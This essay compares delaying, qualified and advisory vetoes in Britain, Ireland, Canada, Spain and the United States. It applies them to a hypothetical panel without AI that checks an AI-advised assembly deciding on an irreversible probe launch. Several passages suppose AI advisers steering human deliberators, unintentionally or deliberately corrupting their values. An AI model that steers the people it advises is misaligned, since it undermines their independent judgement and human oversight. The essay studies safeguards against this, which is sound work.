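# Suspensive and Delaying Vetoes: A Middle Path Between Binding and Advisory Power

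## What a delaying veto is, and why an AI-free body might be given one

A delaying veto, also called a suspensive veto, lets one body delay another body's decision but not block it permanently. The deciding body can still go ahead after waiting a set period or voting for the same proposal again. Louis XVI held a version of this power under the French constitution of 1791, and under the Parliament Acts the House of Lords can delay but not block most bills from the House of Commons. A much newer idea, on which very little has been published, is to give such a veto to a group of people who deliberate without AI, alongside a decision-making body that relies on AI advisers.

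Suppose an assembly of 300 members must decide whether to launch self-copying probes that would settle other star systems under a fixed charter of values. Nobody can recall the probes once they leave. The charter lets the settlers create minds that suffer, so long as the happiness of other minds outweighs the suffering. The members spend months with AI advisers, which lay out arguments, answer objections and model what the settlements would become. They then vote 180 to 120 to launch. Meanwhile, a panel of 50 citizens has studied the same proposal using books, witnesses and discussion among themselves, but no AI. The panel votes 35 to 15 to object. Most of its members do not accept that one being's happiness can make up for another's agony, and they suspect that the assembly came to accept the opposite view too easily.

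If the objection is binding, thirty-five people have decided for everyone that the probes will not launch, even though 180 members wanted the launch and the panel may have misread the charter.

If the panel can only advise, the assembly can launch on the day it receives the objection. The panel then influences members only as far as they read its reasons and find them convincing, and a member who wavers can get a rebuttal from the AI advisers within minutes.

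If the objection delays the launch, the probes wait for, say, a year, and then the assembly votes again, with an ordinary majority enough to launch. The panel cannot win by holding out, so it needs 30 of the 180 supporters to change sides, which would leave a tie and defeat the proposal. In *Presidential Veto Powers*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, Bulmer (2017) discusses presidents who can send a bill back to the legislature, which can then insist on it by a bare majority. He writes that this veto tends to be mostly symbolic against a united majority but can be decisive against an uncertain or divided one, because the delay gives members time to realign and lets them change their minds without losing face.

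### What the different powers are called

An absolute veto stops a decision, and nobody can override it. According to ConstitutionNet's *Absolute Veto*, even a unanimous legislature cannot save the bill. Democratic constitutions rarely give a president this power over policy, though Chile's constitution of 1833 did. Bulmer finds it more often where the objection is that a bill is unconstitutional, because no majority can make an unconstitutional bill constitutional. This reasoning only partly applies to the panel. No majority can make a wrong act right either, but a constitutional dispute has a written text and usually a court whose ruling both sides accept. Because a moral dispute has neither, an absolute veto would give the panel the court's role of settling it.

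A qualified veto can be overridden only by a larger majority than the one that passed the decision, such as two-thirds, which makes it much closer to a binding power than it first appears. In the probe case, two-thirds is 200 votes, so the launch fails by 20 votes even though 180 members, three-fifths of the assembly, support it.

Advisory power is a right to be heard, with no power to stop or delay anything. Singapore's president, for example, must consult a Council of Presidential Advisers before vetoing certain budget decisions but need not follow its advice. Bulmer remarks that if the advice were binding, the real power would lie with the advisers. The same applies to the assembly's own AI advisers, who would hold the real power, whatever their formal role, if members always ended up following their advice.

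The remaining option is the suspensive or delaying veto, a power to hold up a decision until a set time has passed or an ordinary majority has voted for it again. Writers define the term differently. ConstitutionNet's *Suspensive Veto* defines it as a veto that the same parliamentary majority that passed the bill can overrule, so that the president gains at most a temporary delay. Bulmer reserves the term for a veto that holds a bill for a fixed period during which no vote can revive it, and classes a veto that a bare majority can override at once as "weak qualified". In his main example, Ecuador, the legislature must wait a year after a veto and then needs two-thirds to insist on the bill, so a president with the support of slightly more than a third of the legislators can block it for as long as that support lasts. If the term covers this case, little separates a suspensive veto from any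 other veto that a legislature can eventually override. For the panel, the important test is whether the majority that passed a decision can make it stand by passing it again, in which case the veto only delays it. Ecuador's veto fails that test and is better described as a qualified veto with a waiting period before the override vote.

### Four settings

Powers that only delay can still differ widely, mostly in who may trigger the delay, how long it lasts, what vote ends it, and what happens if nobody acts.

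A delaying veto is simple to trigger when one president holds it, but a panel needs a voting threshold. If any one member could trigger a delay, the assembly would almost always be waiting. If the panel had to be unanimous, one dissenter could block the other 49. The 35 who object to the probes would meet a two-thirds threshold (34 votes) but not a three-quarters threshold (38). Constitutions also attach duties to the use of such powers. Ireland's president must hear a Council of State before referring a bill to the Supreme Court, and an American president must send written objections along with a veto. Requiring the panel to give reasons seems easy and well worthwhile, because without them the assembly has nothing to reconsider except that some people object.

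A delaying veto involves two periods, one for raising the objection and one for the delay that follows. Bulmer reports that presidents usually have between 10 and 30 days to decide whether to veto, with Finland's three months an outlier. In Benin the period is 15 days, but the legislature can cut it to five by declaring a bill urgent, so the body under scrutiny controls how much time its critic gets. Such a cut would badly hamper a panel without AI, which reads at human speed while the assembly's advisers read faster. The delay itself need not be set in days. According to *Suspensive Veto*, part of Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, an online archive on the French Revolution, a decree that the king refused under the constitution of 1791 became law once the next two legislatures had passed it, so new members had to agree and not just the old ones after a pause.

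The vote that ends a delay may require a simple majority of those who turn up or an absolute majority of all members. With 250 of the 300 members present, a simple majority is 126 votes and an absolute majority is 151. Under the absolute-majority rule, a bill that first passed with 130 votes would need 21 more the second time, and the delaying veto would work partly like a qualified one. Bulmer also sketches a hybrid that he has not found in any current constitution, in which a supermajority could override at any time and an ordinary majority could override after the waiting period. This would spare legislatures a pointless delay when nearly all members agree. It looks worse for the panel, because if the assembly has gone wrong by all taking the same bad advice, we would expect nearly all members to agree, and they could override the veto immediately in the cases where the check matters most.

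The rules also need to cover what happens when either the vetoing body or the deciding body fails to act. A bill that the president neither signs nor returns becomes law in Argentina after ten working days, while in Benin the same inaction counts as a veto. In the United States the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime, in which case it dies (the "pocket veto"). Now suppose the year runs out and the assembly never schedules its second vote. If the launch goes ahead automatically, the panel has delayed it without making anyone reconsider. If the launch lapses, a crowded calendar can turn a delay into a refusal. Requiring a second vote by a fixed date would avoid both outcomes, though the rule would still have to settle what happens when the assembly misses the date.

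### Why keep a body without AI advice

The assembly in the example is an assisted body, which relies on AI advisers for information, argument or analysis. The panel is an unassisted body, which keeps AI advice out so that its judgement can serve as a check. Excluding AI advice is an odd choice, since on most questions people would rather have the help.

The basic reason is that people who share advisers can also share their errors. When 300 people study a question separately, a large majority is some evidence that the majority is right, because individual mistakes tend to cancel. If all 300 consult the same advisers, or advisers with similar training, a single flaw in the advice can reach every one of them, and the size of the majority is no longer informative. Even without bad intent, the advisers might present one side of a question more fluently or leave out a consideration that their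 training never rewarded. Steering is influence that moves people's conclusions for reasons other than the merits, whether or not anyone intends it. It can also be deliberate. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) separates writing on how a process of moral reflection could go bad from the inside from writing on how outsiders could hijack it. The second category includes an essay by Wei Dai on defending against deliberate attempts by AIs to corrupt human values.

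One common answer is to let AI systems argue and leave the judging to people. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed roughly this in a 2018 interview, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). The AIs would do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people kept the decision about right and wrong, or handed it over only gradually. He thought it reckless to tell very capable AIs to work out what is right and then do it. The probe assembly follows his arrangement, since every vote in it is human. But human voters, however independent, are not a sufficient safeguard if all the arguments they hear come from AIs. A panel that has never heard from those AIs offers some protection that the arrangement lacks.

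The more the two bodies' mistakes tend to fall on different questions, the more protection the arrangement gives. Barring the panel from using AI removes one common cause of error, but others remain. The panel's members read the same news as everyone else, talk to people who use AI all day, and share the blind spots of their time. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was clever and morally serious and still defended slavery. A panel of his contemporaries, even one carefully shielded from outside advice, would probably have agreed with him.

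The panel's independence also leaves it less informed. It may not understand what the charter's technical clauses would do in practice, and it may object on grounds that the AI advisers raised in the first week and answered well. So its objection to the probes could mean that the whole assembly has missed something, or that the panel has misunderstood something an hour with a good adviser would clear up. The assembly may find it hard to tell which, especially if it asks its own advisers to judge.

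### The long reflection

Questions like the one about the probes belong to a larger proposal called the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risks, which threaten to destroy its long-term potential, and then work out what it values before committing itself to any one future. He guesses that this would take centuries or more. MacAskill, who returns to the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), spoke in the interviews that MichaelA collects of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere of a million years. Ord would let people act before they finish reflecting, provided they have enough confidence in their broad aim before each bold and potentially irreversible step. In an endnote he considers delaying humanity's ability to choose options that would close off many others, or requiring a large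 supermajority for them. These are, in outline, the delaying veto and the qualified veto. Critics doubt that humanity can separate the stages so neatly. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* records the objection that eliminating existential risk would itself require large irreversible decisions, such as those about global governance or space settlement. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks whether people who had altered their own minds to reflect better might already have ruled out the best future. If the critics are right, people will continue to face irreversible choices during the reflection, and a body with a power to delay would regularly have cases to consider.

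None of this shows that delay would help. Constitution drafters usually defend a waiting period as time for political passions to cool, but that reason doesn't apply to the probe assembly, which deliberated for months. If its advisers steered it into a mistake, waiting a year will not correct it, and members who keep consulting the same advisers may come back more certain than before. They need something new to consider before the second vote, and the panel's objection is the obvious candidate. So the question is whether a power to delay can keep the value of an outside objection without letting the less informed side decide. A mistaken objection from the panel would delay the launch by a year, whereas the effects of a mistaken launch would last as long as the settlements do. How worthwhile the power is depends on how much harm a year's delay does and on whether the members make use of the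 time.

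## The House of Lords and other chambers that can only delay

The House of Lords, the mostly appointed second chamber of the British Parliament, has held a delaying veto for more than a century. No other chamber has left as full a record of how such a veto works in practice and how governments plan around it.

### From an absolute veto to a year's delay

Until 1911 the Lords could refuse any bill outright. Evans (2024), in *Two Houses go to war*, counts 602 members at the start of the twentieth century, of whom 479 were Conservatives or Liberal Unionists and 88 were Liberals. When the Liberals won a landslide in 1906, the Conservative leader Arthur Balfour encouraged his supporters in the Lords to oppose most of the new government's programme. They blocked an education bill that the Commons had passed by 369 to 177. In 1909 they rejected Chancellor David Lloyd George's budget bill, breaking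 a convention at least 250 years old that the Lords left financial matters to the Commons. Because a government cannot function without raising taxes, the Lords were in effect claiming a say in who held office.

Two general elections followed in 1910, and the Liberals and their allies kept their majority in both. The Lords gave way only when they faced a credible threat that the king would create enough Liberal peers to outvote them. They passed the Parliament Act by 131 to 114 in August 1911. Under its original terms, the Commons could enact a bill without the Lords after passing it in three successive parliamentary sessions, which usually last about a year each. At least two years had to pass between the bill's second reading in the first session, when the Commons voted on its principle, and its final passage by the Commons in the third.

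The Labour government elected in 1945 expected the Lords to resist its plan to nationalise the iron and steel industries, and in 1947 it introduced a bill to cut the requirement to two sessions and one year. The party leaders met in early 1948 to look for a compromise. According to the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005), the Conservatives insisted on at least 12 months from the third reading, the final Commons vote. Labour would accept at most nine months from that vote or a year from the second reading, whichever was longer.

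Labour and the Conservatives were only about three months apart on the length of the delay, but they wanted it for different people. Labour wanted to give the Commons time to reconsider amendments. The Conservatives wanted to give voters time to learn about the issues and form an opinion when it was doubtful what the electorate wanted. Members can reconsider an amendment within weeks, but the public may need a year to take in an unfamiliar question, so it is hard to choose a period before deciding who the delay is for. The Conservative argument seems to fit the probe case better, since the people who have had the least chance to think about the launch are outside the assembly.

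The talks failed, and the Lords rejected the bill in June 1948. Labour then held a special session from 14 September to 25 October. According to Evans, its only purpose was to pass the bill again and have the Lords reject it again. Counting the delay in sessions offered little protection, because the government decided when a session began and ended. But the government still had to wait two years from the bill's second reading in the Commons, which took place on 11 November 1947. The Commons passed the bill for the last time on 14 November 1949, three days after the two years ended, and it became law that December.

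### The present procedure

Under the *Parliament Act 1911*, as amended, a bill can become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes it in two successive sessions and the Lords reject it both times. The Commons must send it to the Lords at least one month before the end of each session, and at least a year must separate its Commons second reading in the first session from its passage by the Commons in the second. The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, then certifies that the bill has met these conditions, and it goes to the monarch for royal assent, the formal step that makes it law. A general election between the two sessions makes no legal difference. The Commons can resolve to stop the bill before it goes for royal assent, but it never has.

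The Lords cannot block a bill indefinitely by failing to vote on it, because a bill counts as rejected unless they pass it unamended or with amendments that both Houses accept. *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's guide for the lawyers who draft government bills, explains that this rule covers bills the Lords never began to consider and bills they passed with minor amendments that the Commons never looked at. In 2000 the Lords gave the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Bill a second reading and one day in committee, then found no more time for it. On the last day of the session the Speaker announced that this amounted to rejection, and the bill became law.

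If the Commons fails to act, the bill dies. In 2007 the Lords rejected a bill to allow fraud trials without a jury. The attorney general had told them that the government would bring it back in the same form, but it never did.

The bill must also stay the same, except for changes that the passage of time makes necessary, such as a new date, and those that represent amendments the Lords made in the first session. Oddly, this means that if MPs add an improvement the Lords did not propose, they lose the right to override and must start again. As a partial remedy, the Act lets the Commons send the Lords a list of suggested amendments with the unchanged bill. These take effect if the Lords accept them, and if the Lords refuse, the Commons can still enact the original. In 1914 H. H. Asquith's government refused to find time for any of the many suggestions on its Irish and Welsh bills, whereas in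 the 1970s a Labour government allowed debate on opposition suggestions that it had no intention of accepting.

MPs can change so little in the second session that the Commons usually hurries through it. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel records that MPs had four hours for all stages of the European Parliamentary Elections Bill when it returned in 1998. In 1991 the War Crimes Bill had no committee stage and no debate at third reading. The procedure guarantees a second vote but gives MPs little reason to deliberate again before it. A panel objecting to the probes would do better under a rule that let the assembly strengthen the charter's protection against suffering without restarting the delay period. Under the British rule, the panel would have to propose that amendment itself or agree to the assembly's version.

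### What the procedure leaves out

The Parliament Acts procedure covers only bills that begin in the Commons, so the Lords can still reject outright a bill that begins in their own House. They also keep an absolute veto over any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts* lists private bills, which apply to particular people or organisations instead of changing the general law, as another exception. The procedure also excludes delegated legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act, because it is not a bill. Where such rules need the approval of both Houses, the Lords can block them permanently, though they very rarely do.

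Backbenchers' bills qualify in law, but the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) considers the procedure usable in practice only for government bills, because a backbencher would need exceptional luck to get the same bill through the Commons twice. This became a practical question with the assisted dying bill of 2024 to 2026.

The exception for extending a Parliament is the most relevant to the probes. Voters can remove a majority that passes bad laws, but not if it has postponed the election, so the 1911 Act kept the Lords' absolute veto over bills that would do this. Launching probes that nobody can recall is more like postponing an election than passing an ordinary bill, because it also prevents later correction. On this reasoning, the panel should have an absolute veto. But when the Lords refuse an extension, the country still gets the election it was due, whereas permanently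 refusing to settle other star systems could be a very large loss.

The Lords can delay money bills, which deal only with taxation, public spending and related matters, for just one month. Evans estimates that in almost every session the Commons sends up between half a dozen and a dozen bills that the Speaker has certified as money bills. The main annual tax bill often doesn't qualify, because it usually also contains some tax administration. According to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, no bill has ever become law under the one-month rule without the Lords' consent, so the rule seems to work entirely by making resistance pointless.

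### When the year starts

The year by which the Lords are usually said to delay a bill starts at its Commons second reading in the first session, before the Lords have received it, and ends when the Commons passes it in the second session. The bill must also spend a month in the Lords, so the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* puts the practical minimum at 13 months. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel measures those 13 months from the first-session second reading to royal assent, and adds that the process can take nearly two years if the second session runs its normal course. A 2001 government white paper, quoted by the House of Lords Library, wrongly measured the year from one second reading to the next.

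Because the year starts at the bill's second reading in the Commons, much of it can pass while the bill is still in the Commons or while the Lords are examining it. The European Parliamentary Elections Bill had its Commons second reading on 25 November 1997. The two Houses were still arguing over it when the session ended on 19 November 1998. The bill then counted as rejected, with only six days of the year remaining. The Commons passed it again on 2 December, the Lords rejected it on 15 December, and it received royal assent on 14 January 1999. The delay was eight weeks, counted from the first rejection.

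The Hunting Act 2004, which banned most hunting of wild mammals with dogs, took much longer. The Commons gave the bill its second reading on 16 December 2002 and passed it on 9 July 2003. The Lords had not finished with it when the session ended on 20 November 2003, so it counted as rejected. The government could have met the one-year condition by mid-December, but it waited about nine months more, until 15 September 2004, when the Commons took the bill through all its stages in a day. The Lords amended it again, and the Houses exchanged messages until the last day of the session, 18 November. The Speaker then certified the bill and it became law, 23 months after the second reading and almost exactly a year after the first rejection.

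The Commons also offered to postpone the start of parts of the ban, but the Lords refused. The original text therefore stood, and the ban began in February 2005, earlier than it would have under the offer.

The starting point would matter even more for the panel. If its year began with the assembly's first debate on the probes, months of deliberation with AI advisers would use up most of the delay before the panel had finished reading. Starting the year on the day of the objection would avoid this and give the assembly no reason to prolong its debate.

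### Seven Acts in more than a century

The Commons has overridden the Lords on seven bills.

| Act | What it did |
|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Granted Ireland home rule, though war suspended it and it never took effect |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Ended the Anglican church's position as the established church in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Cut the Lords' delay from two years to one |
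| War Crimes Act 1991 | Allowed British courts to try certain war crimes from the Second World War |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Introduced proportional representation for European elections |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Lowered the age of consent for homosexual acts |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned most hunting of wild mammals with dogs |

The first three Acts passed without the Lords' consent, all under the original rules, changed the constitution, while most of the later ones dealt with narrower matters. Since 1949, a Conservative government has used the procedure once, in 1991, and Labour governments have used it three times, so neither main party can easily call it illegitimate.

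The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel lists four more bills that governments brought back for a second session with the procedure in mind. The Lords accepted three of them: one on temperance in Scotland in 1913, one on trade unions in 1976, and one nationalising the aircraft and shipbuilding industries in 1977. The government dropped the fourth, on plural voting, when war broke out in 1914. The Commons did not reconsider and reject the bill in any of the eleven cases. This is only weak evidence against the idea that delay changes minds, because the list contains only bills that a government still wanted enough to reintroduce. It omits the fraud trials bill of 2007 and the bills that ministers changed or abandoned earlier because they did not want to wait. The Lords also often back down in the first session because they know the Commons can override them in the next. The Hansard Society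 says that nobody can accurately estimate how often this happens, so the seven Acts are a poor measure of the procedure's influence in either direction.

Under a custom called the Salisbury convention, the Lords also do not vote down a government bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's election manifesto. *The powers of the Lords and Commons compared*, a Politics Teacher page for students, traces the agreement to 1945 and names it after the leader of the Conservative peers, who then faced Britain's first majority Labour government. The Lords can still propose amendments to such a bill, and no court enforces the convention. But peers do pay attention to its reasoning. When they rejected the European elections bill in December 1998, they complained in their motion that "no mandate was sought or given at the last General Election" for closed party lists.

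The convention rests on the assumption that a vote by the electorate settles a question the Lords might otherwise reopen. A panel without AI could show similar restraint if the public had approved the probes at an election. This would be sensible if the voters had formed their views independently of the assembly's AI advisers, but much less so if they had talked to the same systems.

### Whether the Commons can shorten the delay

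The Lords never agreed to the 1949 Act, which shortened the time they could delay a bill. The Commons enacted it under the 1911 procedure for overriding the Lords. Lawyers doubted for decades whether this was valid, and after the hunting ban, people with an interest in fox-hunting took the question to court. They argued that Parliament had delegated a limited power to the Commons and the monarch in 1911, and that a delegate cannot enlarge its own powers. If so, the 1949 Act was invalid, and so was the Hunting Act, which depended on it.

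The case, *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), reached the country's highest court, then a committee of senior judges known as the House of Lords. All nine judges ruled against the hunters. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, held that the 1911 Act had created a second way of making full Acts of Parliament rather than delegating power. The Act applied to "any" public bill, with a few stated exceptions that did not include changes to the Act itself. The Court of Appeal had suggested that the Commons could use the procedure for modest constitutional changes but not fundamental ones. The nine judges rejected that distinction because nothing in the Act's wording supports it and someone would have to decide in each case how large a change was.

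The judges were less united on whether the Commons could first delete the exception for extending a Parliament and then extend its own life. Five thought this would be unlawful, because it would achieve in two steps what the Act forbids in one. Lord Bingham thought the law allowed it, and the other three did not commit themselves. Lord Steyn also suggested that the courts might refuse to accept an Act that abolished their power to review government action. None of these remarks was necessary to decide the case, so they do not bind later courts.

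When the deciding body can shorten a delay in this way, the delaying chamber can hold off the change only for the length of the existing delay. The Commons waited two years to pass the 1949 Act and has had to wait only one since. Lord Carswell raised the possibility of a later Act cutting the period to almost nothing, though he considered it purely theoretical. In 2000 a royal commission on reform of the Lords called this possibility a loophole and recommended requiring the Lords' consent for any amendment to the Parliament Acts. The government proposed no change, and the annotated text of section 2 of the *Parliament Act 1911* still lists the 1949 Act as its only amendment. The Labour government that took office in 2024 introduced a bill to remove the remaining hereditary peers, but the bill left the power of delay as it was.

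A tradition of restraint has probably done more than the law to preserve the Lords' power to delay bills for a year. A new panel would have no such tradition to protect it. An assembly tired of its objections could pass a bill cutting the delay to a week, and the panel could hold up that bill for only a year. The royal commission's remedy would prevent this by giving the panel an absolute veto over changes to its own powers and only a delaying veto over everything else.

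### Ireland, Canada and Spain

Article 23 of the Irish constitution gives the Seanad, the upper house, 90 days from the day it receives a bill. If by then it has rejected the bill, made amendments that the Dáil, the lower house, will not accept, or done nothing, the Dáil can resolve by an ordinary majority to treat the bill as passed by both houses. The bill does not become law unless the Dáil does this within 180 days. As in Britain, the delaying period includes the time spent on scrutiny, so if the Seanad rejects a bill on the eightieth day, it delays the bill by only ten more days. For money bills the period is 21 days.

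Ireland's rules on urgency are much stricter than Benin's. The prime minister must certify that an emergency or a threat to public peace and security makes the bill urgent, the Dáil must vote to shorten the Seanad's time, and the president must agree after consulting the Council of State. Even then, the law expires after 90 days unless both houses extend it. Such a rule would let an assembly act quickly when it needed to, while still giving the panel its full say before the measure became permanent. It would be useless for the probes, because a launch cannot expire.

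The Dáil has overridden the Seanad only twice, in 1959 over the voting system and in 1964 over pawnbrokers. The prime minister appoints 11 of the Seanad's 60 members, which usually gives the government a majority there, so the delaying power's rare use is little evidence of how well it works. In 1959 the Seanad rejected, by a single vote, a bill to replace proportional representation with British-style elections. The Dáil overrode it, and voters then defeated the change in a referendum. The Seanad had evidently been closer to public opinion than the Dáil, but voters would have decided the question without the delay, because every amendment to the Irish constitution needs a referendum.

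In Canada the delaying veto covers only certain constitutional amendments, and the Senate keeps an absolute veto over ordinary bills. Under section 47 of the Constitution Act 1982, if the Senate has not approved such an amendment within 180 days of the House of Commons doing so, the Commons can go ahead by adopting its resolution again. Days when Parliament is prorogued (between sessions) or dissolved for an election do not count, so a government cannot use them to run out the Senate's time. This closes the loophole that the British government exploited in 1948.

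The Canadian Commons has voted to override the Senate twice. In 1988 it readopted the Meech Lake Accord, a package of changes meant to bring Quebec into the constitutional settlement. The accord lapsed two years later when two provinces failed to approve it. The second override concerned an amendment on church-run schools in Newfoundland, which the Commons first approved on 3 June 1996 and readopted on 4 December, four days after the 180 days ran out. The Commons, like the British government in 1949, seems to have treated the delay mainly as a matter of scheduling.

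Spain's Senate can veto a bill within two months of receiving it, or within 20 days if the bill is urgent. It must give reasons, and an absolute majority of senators must support the veto. Under article 90 of the constitution, the lower house, the Congress of Deputies, can override the veto immediately with an absolute majority of its own members, which is 176 of 350. Otherwise, it can override with a simple majority of those voting once two months have passed since the veto. The veto therefore mainly delays governments that rely on abstentions. This arrangement comes close to the hybrid that Bulmer sketched for presidents, with an absolute majority in place of a supermajority.

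Spain's Senate uses its veto far more often than Ireland's does, because the opposition can hold a majority there. The conservative Popular Party won an absolute majority in the Senate in 2023 and has used it to veto several bills from the Socialist-led government. In May 2024 the Senate vetoed the amnesty for people involved in the Catalan independence campaign. Congress overrode the veto about two weeks later by 177 votes to 172, one more than the absolute majority it needed. Waiting would not have lowered that threshold, because the amnesty is an organic law, which always needs an absolute majority in Congress.

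Spain's threshold, an absolute majority, is too low for the panel. The 180 members who voted to launch the probes are well over half of the 300, so they could override the objection on the day it arrived, before anyone had thought about it. A two-thirds threshold, as in Bulmer's hybrid, would make this launch wait out the full period, but it would not force a wait if bad advice had persuaded nearly every member to vote for the launch.

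## Vetoes by presidents and kings, and the vote that overrides them

A bill vetoed by the United States president fails unless two-thirds of each house vote for it again. Congress cannot wait out the veto, as Spain's lower house can do with a Senate veto after two months. The president's power is therefore a qualified veto, which is much stronger than a power to delay. It is still relevant to the panel because override rules differ between countries and between American states, and these differences help show how much a veto's strength depends on the size of the vote needed to override it.

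### The American procedure

A bill that has passed the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. The president can sign the bill or return it, with written objections, to the house where it began. That house enters the objections in its journal and reconsiders the bill. If two-thirds of the members voting support it, the bill and the objections go to the other house, where another two-thirds vote makes it law. Both houses must record how each member voted. The president cannot change the text, so Congress can package provisions he dislikes with others he badly wants, as Miller (2017) points out in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*.

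Alexander Hamilton defended the arrangement in *The Federalist* No. 73, a 1788 essay written to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. He argued that the veto would let the president defend his own powers and would protect the public from bad laws. Without a veto, he warned, a president could lose his powers gradually, through successive resolutions, or all at once in a single vote. McCarty and Poole (1995) quote this warning at the head of their study of presidential bargaining.

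Hamilton's case for the veto didn't need the president to be wiser than the legislature, which one man is unlikely to be. He argued that legislatures sometimes go wrong through haste, faction or a shared passion, and that the risk falls as more people in different situations examine a measure. He thought it improbable that the same bad motive would take hold of every part of a government at the same time and on the same question. This argument relies on errors being independent, and it applies almost unchanged to the panel. The panel need not understand the probes better than the assembly does, provided that the two bodies tend to go wrong on different questions.

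Hamilton admitted that a power to stop bad laws can also stop good ones. He answered that legislatures change the law too often, so losing a few good bills would do little harm. That may be true when a legislature passes many ordinary bills, but it offers little reassurance about a single very large decision, such as whether to settle other star systems.

Hamilton preferred a qualified veto to an absolute one mainly for a psychological reason. British kings had an absolute veto but had not dared to use it for generations. Hamilton expected a president to be just as timid about killing a bill alone, but much readier to send one back with reasons, knowing that it would fail only if more than a third of the legislators voting agreed with him. Because a milder veto would offend less, presidents would use it more, and it would achieve more in practice. The same reasoning supports an even milder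 veto that only delays. Fifty citizens might be reluctant to cancel a launch that 180 members want but feel entitled to ask for a year's delay, though there is a risk that they would ask too often.

### The record up to January 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* lists 2,597 presidential vetoes from 1789 to early in Trump's second term. He issued two more in December 2025, so the total was 2,599 when the House voted on them in January 2026. Congress has overridden 112, or about 4 per cent. The rate is about 7 per cent if we exclude the more than 1,000 pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override.

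These percentages don't measure how often Congress loses a dispute with a president, because presidents choose which bills to veto partly by guessing which vetoes Congress won't override. Congress also often shelves a vetoed bill without a vote, or passes a version the president will sign.

Support for a bill can fall sharply between its first passage and the vote to override a veto, as it did for two bills vetoed in December 2025. One would have helped to finance a drinking-water pipeline in Colorado, and the other concerned a village of the Miccosukee tribe in Florida's Everglades. Congress had passed both unanimously, according to Reuters' *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*. On 8 January 2026, 248 House members voted to override the Colorado veto, according to Barron (2026) in *House Fails to Override Trump Vetoes of Colo., Fla. Projects*. The Florida vote was 236 to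 188. Barron describes the 236 as upholding the veto, but they included 24 Republicans who voted to override it, according to AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado*. Both totals were majorities but fell short of two-thirds. If the president had held only a delaying veto, the House would have passed both bills again.

Most Republicans had raised no objection to the bills the first time and then voted to sustain the vetoes. Trump cited the cost of the pipeline and the tribe's opposition to his immigration policies, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the president's message sounded reasonable to him. But AP reports that Republicans wanted to avoid a fight with the president in an election year over bills of little national importance. Lauren Boebert, the Republican who sponsored the pipeline bill, said some colleagues did not want to go against him. Many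 members therefore probably switched because of who was objecting. The panel would have no such power to pressure the assembly. Fewer members would change sides after it objected, but when some did, it would be more reasonable to credit its arguments.

### From a simple majority to two-thirds

At least 50 countries require more than a simple majority to override a veto, none of them purely parliamentary systems (UN Peacemaker, 2022). *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan, 2018) reports that Argentina, Chile and Mexico follow the American two-thirds rule, while Uruguay and Poland require three-fifths. It lists Brazil, Colombia, Peru and Estonia as simple-majority countries. Brazil's constitution is a little stricter, requiring an absolute majority of each house (257 of 513 deputies and 41 of 81 senators), so absences count against an override.

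| Override rule | Example | Votes needed in the 300-member probe assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting | Estonia | 126 if 250 vote, 151 if all do |
| Absolute majority of all members | Brazil | 151 |
| Three-fifths | Uruguay | 180 if all vote |
| Two-thirds | United States | 200 if all vote |

The 180 members who voted to launch the probes would exactly meet the three-fifths threshold, so the panel would need to win over one of them to block an override. It would need to win over 30 under a simple majority rule and none under a two-thirds rule.

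The threshold also affects which bills a legislature tries to pass. Miller explains this with a standard model in which policies lie along a line and everyone prefers the option closer to their own ideal. Suppose a legislature of 15 is deciding how much to spend on a water project. One member wants $10 million, the next $20 million, and so on up to $150 million. The state now spends $50 million and will continue to unless a bill becomes law. The president wants $40 million. Without a veto, the legislature settles on $80 million, the eighth member's choice. Seven members want less and seven want more, so any other figure would lose to it in a majority vote.

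If the president vetoes the $80 million bill, the members who want the most spending are the most willing to override him. Whether the override succeeds depends on the last member whose vote they need, whom political scientists call the override pivot.

- Under a simple majority they need eight votes, so the pivot is the member who wants $80 million, and the override succeeds.
- Under three-fifths they need nine, and the pivot wants $70 million. The bill is $10 million away from that and present spending is $20 million away, so the override still succeeds.
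- Under two-thirds they need ten, and the pivot wants $60 million. Present spending is now the closer option, so the veto stands.
- Under three-quarters they need 12, and the pivot wants $40 million, so no increase at all can survive a veto.

Legislators who anticipate this will pass a $69 million bill instead of an $80 million one under the two-thirds rule. The member who wants $60 million slightly prefers that to leaving spending at $50 million, so the president cannot stop the bill, but the threat of a veto has reduced it by $11 million. In a model where everyone knows what everyone else wants, vetoes affect bills because legislators anticipate them, and a president never needs to issue one.

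Presidents issue vetoes that are then overridden, partly because nobody knows exactly how the legislators who would decide an override will vote. *When Congress Prevails*, a study of Ecuador and Peru from 1995 to 2017, argues that overrides are more likely when a president faces many small parties, because it is harder to predict what the party with the deciding votes wants. Another reason, according to Miller, is that a legislature may pass a popular bill hoping that the president will veto it and voters will blame the president.

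A high threshold helps some presidents more than others. One who wanted to spend $70 million would sign the $80 million bill under any of these rules, because it is closer to his view than current spending is. The threshold matters when the president is further from the majority than the override pivot is. Similarly, a two-thirds rule would add most to the panel's influence when its views were far from the assembly's. The panel might be in that position because it had spotted a serious mistake or because it had misunderstood the charter.

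### What the threshold is worth to an American governor

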